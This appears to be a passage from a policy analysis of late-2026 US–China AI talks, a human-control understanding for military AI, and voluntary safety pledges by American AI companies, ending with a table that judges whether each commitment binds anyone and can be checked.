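Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. During Xi Jinping's state visit soon afterwards, both governments announced a permanent dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for it. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council "in November".

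In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would help them develop a common standard of evidence. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

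The incident channel also lacked published rules a week later. Neither government had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), claims that the main disagreement is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether each side may set its own threshold for an alert. The commentary is a weak source for confidential talks, but any withdrawal pact would raise the same issue. A government that could set its own threshold could stay silent about almost anything.

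Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a similar understanding between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons.

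It is uncertain how much the two presidents settled. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even with good monitoring, the agreement would let a country keep using a misaligned AI as long as a person approved its major operations.

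It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place in November. The presidents' meeting touched on AI, but it was a summit rather than a working session between officials. On 24 November, an op-ed in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the exchange as due that month. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the 27th as the confirmed date. Neither government appears to have published an account of such a meeting by early December, though one may have happened without publicity. The two militaries were meanwhile holding regular talks on crisis communication and avoiding unsafe encounters at sea, so a missed date would not mean that contact had broken down.

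### Promises by American companies

Companies also made promises in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match it.

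Evaluators who work inside a company can see failures that do not show up in the finished model, including some the company might prefer to keep quiet. A competitor could learn from them that its rival was taking precautions. But the pledge is voluntary, and letting evaluators in does not commit a company to withdrawing a model they criticize. The pledge would reassure competitors more if evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission.

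Amodei's other two steps depend on other people. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that wanted to slow down together might need the government's approval. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" has no legal force, so signing it does not oblige a developer to withdraw anything.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own procedures, but this helps only if the procedures are strict. The accord covers only American companies, so it gives them no assurance about China.

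| Commitment | Does it bind anyone? | Can others check it? | Does it cover withdrawing a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Only to further talks | Only if the governments report on their meetings | No |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed, but with no published duty to report | No published procedure | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Not in writing | No published procedure | No |
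| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledge | Partly, depending on access and freedom to publish | No |
| Amodei's proposals for industry and global cooperation | No | Not yet | Only if a later agreement includes it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Not legally | Partly, through external auditors | Not in the terms the Associated Press describes |

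These commitments all fall far short of the pact in Proposition 2, but some could lead to it. In the Caixin op-ed, Abiri, the critic of deregulation, suggests that the next round of talks should cover what developers must do before releasing a system. If the two governments agreed on even a few tests that every advanced model had to pass, they would have a shared definition of failure and could then discuss what a country must do when its own model fails. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
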